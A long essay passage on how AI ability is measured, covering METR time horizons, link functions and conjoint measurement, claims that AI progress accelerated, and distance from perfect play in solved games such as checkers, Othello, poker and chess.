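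The November update partly covers open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On other tasks, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The difference is likely because developers can use reinforcement learning more easily when a program can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics.

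Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work. OpenAI's figures partly support this. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the company's coding agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March 2026, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent.

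Taking the logarithmic midpoint of each range and drawing METR's curve through the two results gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours by the autumn. Both are far below the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview, but the horizon more than doubled in well under a year. The comparison is rough because it uses only two points per curve and different models. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. If they moved on to harder work of the same length, these figures understate the growth in ability.

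## Whether a rescaled score measures ability

METR's estimated time horizon rose from just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months later. If ability were proportional to the horizon in hours, that one update would have added more ability than all earlier AI progress, which hardly anybody believes. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, but the same conclusion would follow whenever a measure more than doubles in one step. On a logarithmic scale the update looks more ordinary, at 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

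Research on how long people take to answer test questions gives some reason to measure ability by the logarithm of a model's time horizon rather than by the horizon in hours. In a widely used model that Jo and Wilson describe, the logarithm of the time taken depends additively on the person's speed and the item's demands, so each equal increase in speed divides the time by the same factor. If ability works like speed, a system whose horizon doubles every few months may be improving steadily rather than exponentially. But both scales rank the systems in the same order, and METR's data fit both equally well.

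### The argument from the link function

The general argument against reading sizes into rescaled scores has four steps:

1. Test results show which of two systems is better, but not by how much.
2. Any transformation that always turns a higher number into a higher number preserves this order.
3. The spacing between systems therefore comes from the link function, the curve that the analyst assumes.
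4. Claims about spacing, such as "progress has doubled", are therefore only as good as that assumption.

The choice of curve can matter. The system in the earlier example, which scores 50, 75, 90 and 96.4 percent in successive years, improves in equal steps of log-odds. Its yearly gains shrink when measured in probits (0.67, 0.61 and 0.52) but grow when measured in the logarithm of the error rate (0.69, 0.92 and 1.03).

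Raw percentages depend on the assumption too. Jo and Wilson trace the use of plain accuracy to classical test theory, which treats a score as a true score plus random error. Averaging right answers assumes every question is equally informative about ability.

Increasing transformations preserve the order of single scores, but they can change the order of averages. Suppose system A scores 50 on each of two tests, and system B scores 20 and 75. A has the higher average, 50 to 47.5. If we square every score, B has the higher average, about 3,010 to 2,500. So even a ranking can depend on the scale if it combines several tests.

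Some claims about size and speed, however, hold on every scale. If one gap lies entirely inside another, it is the smaller of the two. If one developer's models take six months to get from one level to a higher one, and another's take a year to cover the same range, the first developer was faster. The link function matters when we compare gaps in different parts of the scale, as people usually do when they ask whether progress is speeding up.

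### Equal gaps without a link function

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that test results only rank systems. A table of each system's success rate on each item contains more information than a ranking. Suppose system A solves item 1 as often as system B solves the harder item 2. B's advantage over A then exactly offsets the difference in difficulty between the items. If B also solves item 1 as often as system C solves item 2, then C's advantage over B offsets the same difference, so the gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C. This reasoning uses only the equality of certain success rates and requires no assumption about the curve that connects ability to success.

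The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out the general theory in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964). It applies when two factors, here the system's ability and the item's easiness, combine by addition. One can test whether they do. The table below gives the success rates of three systems on three items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
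| System A | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| System B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| System C | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Every item ranks the systems in the same order, and every system finds item 1 hardest and item 3 easiest. But no link function can make ability and easiness add up here. A does better on item 2 than B does on item 1, so

A + item 2 > B + item 1

B does better on item 3 than C does on item 2, so

B + item 3 > C + item 2

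Adding the two inequalities and cancelling what appears on both sides gives

A + item 3 > C + item 1

A should therefore do better on item 3 than C does on item 1, but A's rate is 40 percent and C's is 50 percent. This pattern violates double cancellation, a condition in Luce and Tukey's theory. If a large enough table satisfies double cancellation and a few other conditions, it determines the gaps between systems up to the choice of unit.

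Supporters of the Rasch model answer the link-function argument on these grounds. In that model, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, so the true success rates satisfy double cancellation. Perline, Wright and Wainer made the connection in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979). If the Rasch model fits, one logit of ability offsets one logit of difficulty everywhere on the scale, and equal steps have a meaning beyond the analyst's choice of curve.

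The reply is good in principle but rarely applies to AI benchmarks. The Rasch model requires all items to have equal discrimination, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected on every benchmark they tested. The two-parameter model and ECI allow discrimination to vary, but still assume that the curves for all items or benchmarks are shifted and stretched versions of the same basic shape. Jo and Wilson point to a looser alternative called Mokken scaling, which lets each item have its own rising curve. Under that model, you can stretch the ability scale unevenly and redraw the items' curves to match, so the sizes of the gaps between abilities lose their meaning.

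Checking for double cancellation also requires fairly precise success rates for each system on each item. These are very hard to get for people, who remember a question after seeing it once. An AI system can attempt the same question a thousand times without remembering earlier attempts, so a researcher could run the test. Average scores, like those behind ECI, are too coarse for this test.

Even a table that passes does not fully determine the scale. If abilities and difficulties add on one scale, their exponentials multiply on another and give identical predictions. This is why multiplicative strengths and additive Elo ratings can both fit the same games. Treating equal gaps on the additive scale as equal differences in ability is a convention, though a natural one.

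### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that psychologists should establish whether an attribute is a quantity before they build scales to measure it. In *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997), he treats the claim that an attribute is a quantity as a scientific hypothesis that could be false, and says psychologists mostly assume it is true. Stevens made it easier to skip this step by defining measurement as assigning numbers according to rules, since almost any scoring rule then counts as measurement.

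An attribute can have an order without being a quantity. Suppose one person can count, a second can also multiply, and a third can do both and also calculus. They can be ordered by ability because each can do everything the previous one can and more. But this order doesn't imply that the difference between the first two is larger than, smaller than or equal to the difference between the last two.

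Michell also raises an objection to the Rasch model that he calls the Rasch paradox. If chance played no part in people's answers, everyone would solve every item below their ability and fail every item above it, so the answers would show only the order of people and items. The Rasch model gets its information about the spacing between them entirely from mistakes that a test-taker of that ability would not always make. Better control over testing conditions should improve a measurement, but perfect control would leave the model with no information about spacing.

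Some of the variation is arguably part of what we want to measure, at least in games, where winning is the point. A player who beats another in 60 percent of games is less dominant than one who wins 90 percent. This argument is less convincing for tests, because the size of a logit then depends on how erratic the test-takers are, and strong and weak systems may not be equally erratic. Jo and Wilson add that AI systems' mistakes are often systematic. A change in a question's wording or format can shift performance in one direction, while the statistical models treat mistakes as independent noise.

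I think Michell is right that a good fit to a logistic curve doesn't establish that ability is a quantity. But his objection doesn't rule out that it is one, and a scale may be useful even if its spacing is unproven.

### Predicting things outside the test

Most people who use ability scales defend them by what they predict. On this view, there is reason to trust a scale somewhat if equal steps on it correspond to regular changes in compute, task length or job performance, and nobody has to prove first that its units are equal.

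Physicists faced a similar problem with early thermometers, because they had no better instrument for checking whether the degrees were evenly spaced. As Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the nineteenth-century physicist Henri Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air. Regnault could therefore prefer air thermometers without knowing the true temperature.

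Researchers could similarly build two indices from separate sets of AI benchmarks and check whether both give the same relative gaps between models. Ho and colleagues report a linear relationship between ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizons, which is a partial check of this kind, but both measures assume an S-shaped link function.

Accurate prediction alone can't show which spacing of a scale is right. If a scale predicts the logarithm of task length with a straight line, the exponential of that scale predicts task length equally well with a power law. There can be reason to prefer one scale over another if it makes many separate relationships simple at once, as temperature eventually did for gases, engines and heat flow. AI ability scales have a few such relationships so far, mostly with compute and with each other.

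### Two disputes about shape

The choice of scale can affect whether a gap in test scores appears to grow. Several studies found that the gap in reading scores between Black and white American children widened during the first years of school, which suggested that schools might be making it worse. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang rescaled the scores in ways that kept every child's rank. In one national survey, plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap, and in another they greatly reduced it. Bond and Lang concluded that all the growth up to the end of first grade probably came from decisions about scaling.

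Suppose one child's score rises from 20 to 60 and another's from 25 to 70. The gap doubles from 5 points to 10, but on a logarithmic scale it shrinks, because the second child's lead falls from 25 percent to 17 percent. Blaming the school for a wider gap would require a reason to count a point at 60 as equal to a point at 20.

A similar dispute concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow, with small models scoring near zero on a task and larger ones abruptly doing well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. If a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 17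 to 59 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp jumps turned into gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92 percent of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the right option highest.

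Later work suggests that this can't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a threshold, then improved, even with smoothly graded scores. Partial credit also isn't always the better measure. A bank that needs correct sums has little use for four right digits out of five, so for the bank the sudden improvement is real.

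### The acceleration dated to 2024

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. For each measure, it fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, to the earlier results. It then compared how well the curves predicted later results, with the following six months as the main test.

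On the first three measures, a single straight line did worse than separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and other models. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. The conclusion also held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways, including one designed to stop more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

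This is good evidence that the scores began to rise faster. It is weaker evidence that ability did, because a test that compares curves takes the vertical scale as given. Stretching the lower part of the scale enough could turn the best models' slow and then fast growth into one steady trend. But if reasoning models and other models rose through the same range of scores at different speeds, the faster group would be faster on any scale.

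A kink in METR's horizon could come from the measure itself. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, and each doubling of task length adds half a unit of difficulty up to ten minutes but only a quarter of a unit beyond that. The horizon will double twice a year until it reaches ten minutes and four times a year afterwards, even though ability rises at a constant rate. METR's longest horizons passed ten minutes between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so a change in the kind of task around that length would look like an acceleration at roughly that time.

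The agreement of the three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that developers have deliberately targeted these subjects, whose answers are easy to check. A single straight line fitted best on WeirdML V2, which allows five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that Epoch AI says has received less attention in training. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a break. Most likely, progress on checkable tasks did speed up, by an amount that depends on the scale, and there is little evidence for other tasks.

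Converting a gain from one scale to another can make the problem worse. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Claude Mythos Preview's gain on the Epoch index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. That would raise the horizon from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87, far beyond what METR's tasks could measure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites a chart by Naam that shows Mythos Preview close to trend on the index. He also points out that scores on METR's tasks are still far from their ceiling if one requires 80 or 95 percent success instead of 50.

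### METR's report on Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

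Those two stretches cover different ranges of the index. If a point above the October 2025 level represents about half as much ability as a point below it, Anthropic's pace hardly changed. A change in what the benchmarks test could reduce the ability each point represents by that much. Switching from one common link function to another probably wouldn't, provided the newer benchmarks are hard enough to keep scores away from 100 percent.

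METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Other ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR says this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

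Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may overstate general improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. An earlier estimate, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models.

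Besides the index, METR used staff interviews and internal records, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Some of those records could avoid the problem of spacing. For example, stretching the scale doesn't change how much less compute developers need each year to reach a fixed score. The newsletter thezvi lists historical data on algorithmic efficiency among the material METR could see. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether it supports the doubling. The published figures are decent evidence that Anthropic's models now gain index points about twice as fast. METR judges that their ability also grows twice as fast, but readers have to take much of that judgement on trust.

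Revenue has a real zero and equal units, but it is also an imperfect measure of ability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He attributes the rise in the growth rate largely to Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a bigger part of the total, while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. For example, if one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has 10 and grows tenfold, their total revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company has sped up. Revenue also measures what customers will pay, which can change even if ability doesn't.

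### Bounded scores and unbounded scales

A capped score does not imply that the ability behind it has a cap. The ferry company has perfect punctuality, yet its boats keep getting faster. Any quantity, however large it can grow, can produce a bounded score in the same way.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an ability has no limit because its scale has none. Nothing can travel faster than light, but physicists also describe motion by a quantity called rapidity, which has no upper limit. At 90, 99 and 99.9 percent of the speed of light, an object's rapidity is 1.47, 2.65 and 3.80. Rapidity is half the log-odds of (1 + v)/2, where v is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light. It is useful because rapidities along a straight line add, while speeds don't. Rapidity goes to infinity as speed approaches the speed of light, which is still a limit. In the same way, log-odds go to infinity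 as accuracy approaches 100 percent, whether or not there is anything left to learn about the task.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence tests both inferences, because it is bounded by construction. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define the intelligence of an agent π as its average success over all computable environments μ, with more weight on simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

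V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, which Legg and Hutter require to be between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent's intelligence can exceed 1.

That bound alone does not show how much better agents can become in ways people care about, because it comes from capping the rewards and choosing weights with a finite sum. An environment whose shortest program takes 1,000 bits can contribute at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to the score. If a board game needs a program that long, the difference between a beginner and a perfect player changes the score by no more than this, even though any spectator could see the difference. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*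 (2015) that this choice can drastically change an agent's score.

Replacing an agent's intelligence score Υ with −ln(M − Υ), where M is the highest score any agent can reach, removes the top of the scale. Agents keep the same order, and their scores can now rise without limit. But the definition of intelligence still has a best possible agent, a theoretical one called AIXI that no computer could run, and its score on the new scale is infinite. Whether any agent can do better than a given one depends only on their order, so rescaling can't change it.

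## Distance from perfect play in solved and partly solved games

Solving a game can show whether better play is possible, which rescaling a score can't do. Solving a game means working out its game-theoretic value, the result when neither side makes a mistake. Researchers can then compare a player with the best possible play as well as with other players.

### Weakly and strongly solved games

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved when we know its value but not how to achieve it. On large Hex boards, for example, the first player can always win, but nobody knows how. A game is weakly solved when we also know a strategy that achieves the value from the starting position. It is strongly solved when we know the value of every position that can arise.

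In a game that is drawn with perfect play, a weak solution only has to avoid losing, so a program that follows it may let an opponent who blunders escape with a draw. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes a level between weak and strong solutions, which covers every position that can arise as long as at least one player never errs. A program with that solution wins whenever its opponent blunders into a lost position. Takizawa computed one for Othello on a 6×6 board. An attempt to list every reachable position on the same board ran out of storage after more than four trillion.

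### Four measures of distance

Suppose that a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and that v is the value of the starting position for player A. In a game without chance or hidden information, A's own moves can never raise the value of A's position, because the value already assumes that A will find the best move. They can only preserve it or give some of it away. The same is true of B, so

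A's result = v − (value A gave away) + (value B gave away)

If perfect play leads to a draw and A wins, B gave away half a point more than A did. If the game ends in a draw, either nobody erred or the errors cancelled out. Results therefore depend only on the difference between the two players' errors, so they are not enough on their own to measure either player's distance from perfect play.

| Measure | What it counts | What one needs to know about the optimum |
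|---|---|---|
| Errors against a perfect database | Moves that give away value | The exact value of every position examined |
| Exploitability | How far below the game's value a strategy falls against its worst possible opponent | The game's value, or bounds on it |
| Average loss per move | The drop in a stronger engine's evaluation | Nothing exact, since the engine's judgement stands in for the true value |
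| Handicap | The head start that makes a contest even | How a perfect player would do, or the strongest available player as a substitute |

### Checkers, Othello and chess endgames

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Researchers began trying to solve it in 1989 and built a database backwards from the end of the game. They started with positions that had one piece on the board, then two, and continued until they had the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. They also searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play reached the database. In 2007 they announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

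Anyone who loses from the standard starting position must therefore have made a mistake, but a player may make several mistakes and still draw. Marion Tinsley, whom *Checkers Is Solved* describes as the greatest player ever, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. That record doesn't show how many mistakes his opponents failed to exploit. The database could identify his mistakes once ten pieces were left, but counting earlier ones would require position values that the proof often doesn't contain, so applying his endgame error rate to whole games would be an extrapolation.

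Othello is far larger, with roughly 10²⁸ positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that perfect play on the standard 8×8 board also leads to a draw. The proof required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which meant searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. Takizawa describes the result as just above the threshold for a weak solution, and the resulting program isn't guaranteed to exploit an opponent's blunder. He can't entirely rule out hardware errors, but thinks they are very unlikely to change the conclusion.

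Much of the Othello computation went into positions where one side already seemed clearly winning. Leaving them out would have saved a lot of time, but the result would no longer have been a proof, because it would have relied on an engine's evaluations of those positions instead of their known values.

Chess endgame databases cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Many also record how many moves a win takes, which reveals imperfect play that doesn't change the result. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with queen against rook, with the defending moves taken from a database. Perfect play could win from either of his two starting positions in 31 moves. He failed to win the first within the 50 moves that the rules allow, and won the second by capturing the rook on the 50th. He never gave away the win in the second game, so a count of value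 errors would be zero, but he took 19 moves more than necessary.

### Exploitability in poker

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so positions after the deal don't have a single fixed value, and good play includes random bluffing. Researchers instead measure how a strategy does against an opponent who knows it exactly and responds as well as possible. The strategy's exploitability is how far its average winnings against that opponent fall below the value of the game.

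In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), Bowling, Burch and colleagues describe Cepheus, a program they first announced in 2015 that plays two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 of these units per hand, because the forced bet is a full big blind in one seat and half a big blind in the other.

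Cepheus learned by playing against itself and adjusting each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done. After 900 processor-core years of computation, its exploitability was 0.986 units per hand. This figure can be calculated without an exact solution to the game. As dealer, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 units per hand on average against any opponent, and in the other seat it holds any dealer to at most 89.7. The true value of being dealer therefore lies between these numbers. Half the difference between them, about 1 unit, is the program's exploitability averaged over the two seats.

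Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved" because a human lifetime is too short to detect an error this small. Someone who played 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day over 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of one hand is about 5 big blinds, so the standard error of the average is 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. Multiplying by 1.64, for one-sided 95 percent confidence, gives 1.05 thousandths. Cepheus's error is smaller than this, so even a perfect exploiter would have more than a one in 20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play.

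Unlike ratings, this result doesn't extrapolate from a sample of opponents, because the calculation covers every possible one. The difference is large in practice, as the results for some earlier programs show (all figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand):

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
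| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

The 2009 version of Hyperborean did slightly better against Cepheus than the 2008 version did, but a perfect exploiter would have won about 65 percent more from the 2009 version. KataGo's results against ordinary Go opponents were also misleading about how exploitable it was.

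### Rating chess players by their moves

Nobody has solved chess, so beyond the endgame databases there are no exact values to compare moves with. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, use a strong engine's evaluations instead. Ideally the engine is so much stronger than the players that it is "relatively omniscient". Judging moves also provides more data than game results do. A professional might play only 50 games in a year, but if each contains 30 important decisions, there are 1,500 moves to judge.

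Their model predicts how often a player of a given strength will choose each legal move. If the best move has probability p₀, a move that is worse by δ has probability

p = p₀^E, where E = e^((δ/s)^c)

The numbers s and c describe the player's skill. A small s means that the player notices small differences between moves, and a large c means that they rarely play very bad ones. The loss δ is in pawns, but the model shrinks it when one side is far ahead, because players are less careful about small differences then. (Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, prints a minus sign in the exponent E, but that would make worse moves more likely than the best one, so it is evidently a slip.)

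Suppose a level position offers only two moves, and one is half a pawn worse. The chance of choosing the worse move is about 17 percent with the values of s and c fitted to players rated 2700, and about 22 percent with those fitted to players rated 2200. It is hard to tell the two players apart from one such decision, but it can be done from 1,500.

To turn moves into ratings, Regan estimated the average error that players of each strength would make on one standard set of positions. The average was 0.057 for players rated 2700 and 0.088 for those rated 2200. A straight line through six such points gives

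rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

This method can show differences between players that game results don't. Garry Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov drew 19 of the 20 games from the 10th to the 29th in their 1984 world championship match. From their moves in those games, Regan rates Kasparov at 3042 and Karpov at 2957, far above their official ratings of 2715 and 2705. They may have played exceptionally well, but quiet games also offer fewer chances to make mistakes.

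### How high a perfect chess player would rate

For an average error of zero, the formula gives a rating of 3571. Regan therefore puts perfect play, as measured by the engine Rybka 3 at a search depth of 13, at under 3600. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, which cover average errors from 0.088 down to 0.057. To reach zero, the line has to continue for almost twice the width of that range.

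A curve in which ratings rise linearly with the negative logarithm of the error fits the same six points slightly better, and it has no maximum rating. On this curve, a player with an average error of 0.01 would be rated about 4,600, compared with about 3,400 on the original line. The data don't show which is right, because no human plays that accurately.

The engine is also imperfect. A player who always chose Rybka's top-ranked move would have an average error of zero, even when that move was wrong, and a perfect player would sometimes lose points for choosing a different one. A stronger engine would reduce this problem, but only a solution of chess could remove it. Many of the small losses may not strictly be errors, since a move that lowers the evaluation by a fifth of a pawn can still leave the game a theoretical draw.

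Regan supports the estimate with an argument from draws. If a human rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against a perfect player and loses the rest, the human scores 1 percent, which corresponds to a gap of 798 Elo points. That puts the perfect player at about 3600. But one game in fifty is a guess. If the human drew one game in five, the perfect player's rating would be about 3180, and if the human drew one in 500, it would be about 4000.

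In small-board Hex, by contrast, Jones could measure the gap directly because MoHex provided a perfect opponent.

### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Researchers have solved the game on a 5×5 board but not on the full 19×19 board, so nobody has played a full-size handicap game against a known perfect player. Before programs overtook people, professionals commonly guessed that they would need three or four extra stones for an even game against a perfect player.

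Matches against programs give a rough lower bound on the gap between the best humans and perfect play. Ke Jie, then one of the best players in the world, took a two-stone handicap against Tencent's program Fine Art in 2018 and lost. In 2019 Lee Sedol took two stones against the South Korean program HanDol in two games, winning one and losing the other. These few games suggest that the best humans were around two stones weaker than the programs of the time, or perhaps slightly more. A perfect player would be at least as strong as those programs, but estimating how much stronger requires extrapolating from the games played so far.

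Handicap games also measure the ability to provoke mistakes, which is distinct from perfect play. If the extra stones give the weaker player a theoretical win, every move the stronger player can make is a theoretical loss, so a database of wins and losses could not rank those moves. To win, the stronger player needs the opponent to make a mistake. Programmers have adapted the chess engine Leela Chess Zero to start without a knight, and it has beaten grandmasters in fast games from positions that a perfect opponent would almost certainly win.

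### Draws and unbalanced openings

If perfect play leads to a draw, a perfect player can't beat a nearly perfect one very often. Suppose that the weaker player loses a share q of their games and draws the rest. The perfect player scores (1 + q)/2, so

rating gap = 400 log₁₀( (1 + q) / (1 − q) )

| Games the weaker player loses | Perfect player's score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 0.35 |
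| 1% | 50.5% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 920 |

When q is small, the gap is about 347q. A player who goes from losing one game in 100 to losing one in 1,000 therefore gains only about three rating points. In a game without draws, the same improvement against a fixed opponent would add about 400 points. Top ratings in a game that usually ends in a draw can thus level off well before the players stop making mistakes.

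Engine chess is now close to this situation. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2020) reports that when AlphaZero played chess against itself, about 88 percent of games were draws at one second per move and about 98 percent at one minute. Engines have improved since, so the best ones probably draw at least as often when they start from the normal position and have plenty of time. If 98 percent of games are draws, an engine that wins all the rest leads by only seven Elo points.

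Tournament organisers therefore often start engine games from positions where one side has a clear advantage, and have each pair of engines play both sides. Suppose engine A wins 70 percent of its games with the better side, engine B wins 50 percent of its games with the better side, and the rest are drawn. A's average score over both sides is 55 percent, a lead of 35 Elo points. From the normal starting position, the same engines might be three Elo points apart.

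The best starting positions for telling two engines apart are near the boundary between a draw and a win, for the same reason that the most informative test items are close to the test-taker's ability. If the advantage is too large, each engine wins with the better side and they split every pair of games. The rating gap therefore depends on the openings as well as the engines, and it partly reflects how the engines handle positions that neither would have allowed. Checkers organisers similarly draw the first three moves at random, because players find the standard starting position boring.

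### Perfect play and setting traps

A position often has several moves that preserve its value, but some are much harder for a fallible opponent to answer. Gévay and Danner (2014), in *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*, tested how much this matters in a game where players place stones and slide them around a board, and whoever gets three in a row removes one of the opponent's stones. Perfect play leads to a draw. A program that follows an ordinary strong solution never loses, but it treats all draws alike, and even novices often draw against it.

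Gévay and Danner built a second program that also plays perfectly but prefers some draws to others. It steers towards combinations of stones, such as six against three, in which a large share of the possible positions are wins for it. The idea is that an opponent with few ways to draw will often miss them. The program works out these preferences backwards from the end of the game, so it can plan for such positions long before they arise.

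Against a search program at its weakest setting, the second program won 57 percent of its games and the ordinary one won 17 percent. When the opponent searched eight times as many positions per move, they won 25 and 12 percent. On a games website, the second program won 18 of 36 games against players with the title of master, while the ordinary one won 11 of 47. The two programs may not have faced the same masters, but the second program also won more often in the more controlled matches against the search program.

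If the other games against masters were draws, as they should be for a player that never errs, the second program was about 191 Elo points ahead of its opponents and the ordinary one about 83. Yet the two programs would draw every game against each other. So even in a solved game, perfect play has no single rating, because the rating depends on which perfect player is measured and against which opponents.

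The program never gives up value to set these traps. In games with hidden information, fully exploiting an opponent usually means taking a risk. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses at random breaks even against everybody, including a person who always plays rock. Switching to paper wins every round until the opponent notices and plays scissors.

In poker, a cautious player can win far less than one that fully exploits its opponent. Cepheus won 22.5 units per hand from Hyperborean 2008, while a perfect exploiter would have won 266.8, about twelve times as much. However, the exploiter would need to know Hyperborean's strategy exactly, and could lose heavily if it used the same tactics against another opponent.

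A perfect player that never sets traps is therefore the safest player, but not necessarily the strongest against fallible opponents. In a league of ordinary players, it might win 23 percent of its games and draw the rest, for an average score of about 62 percent. A more adventurous player that wins 60 percent, draws 30 percent and loses 10 percent would average 75 percent and finish higher, even if it never beat the perfect player.

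## Known limits outside games: error floors, entropy and proven bounds

For most tasks outside solved games, nobody knows the best possible result. But people can sometimes show that it lies between the best solution found so far and a bound that no solution can beat. The difference between these two values, called the optimality gap, is the most that anyone could still gain.

### A tour of 1.9 million cities

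The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list. University of Waterloo's *World TSP* keeps the records for a list of 1,904,711 towns, villages and research bases around the world. Yuichi Nagata found the shortest known tour in October 2025, at 7,515,755,912 metres. In 2007, a program called Concorde had proved that no tour can be shorter than 7,512,218,268 metres, so

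gap = (7,515,755,912 − 7,512,218,268) / 7,512,218,268 = 0.0471%

Nagata's tour is therefore at most 3,538 kilometres too long, and it may already be the shortest.

Concorde finds lower bounds by loosening the problem. A real tour either uses the link between two cities or doesn't, but Concorde also allows fractions of links, as long as they obey rules that every real tour obeys. Since every real tour is still allowed, the shortest solution to the looser problem can't be longer than the shortest tour.

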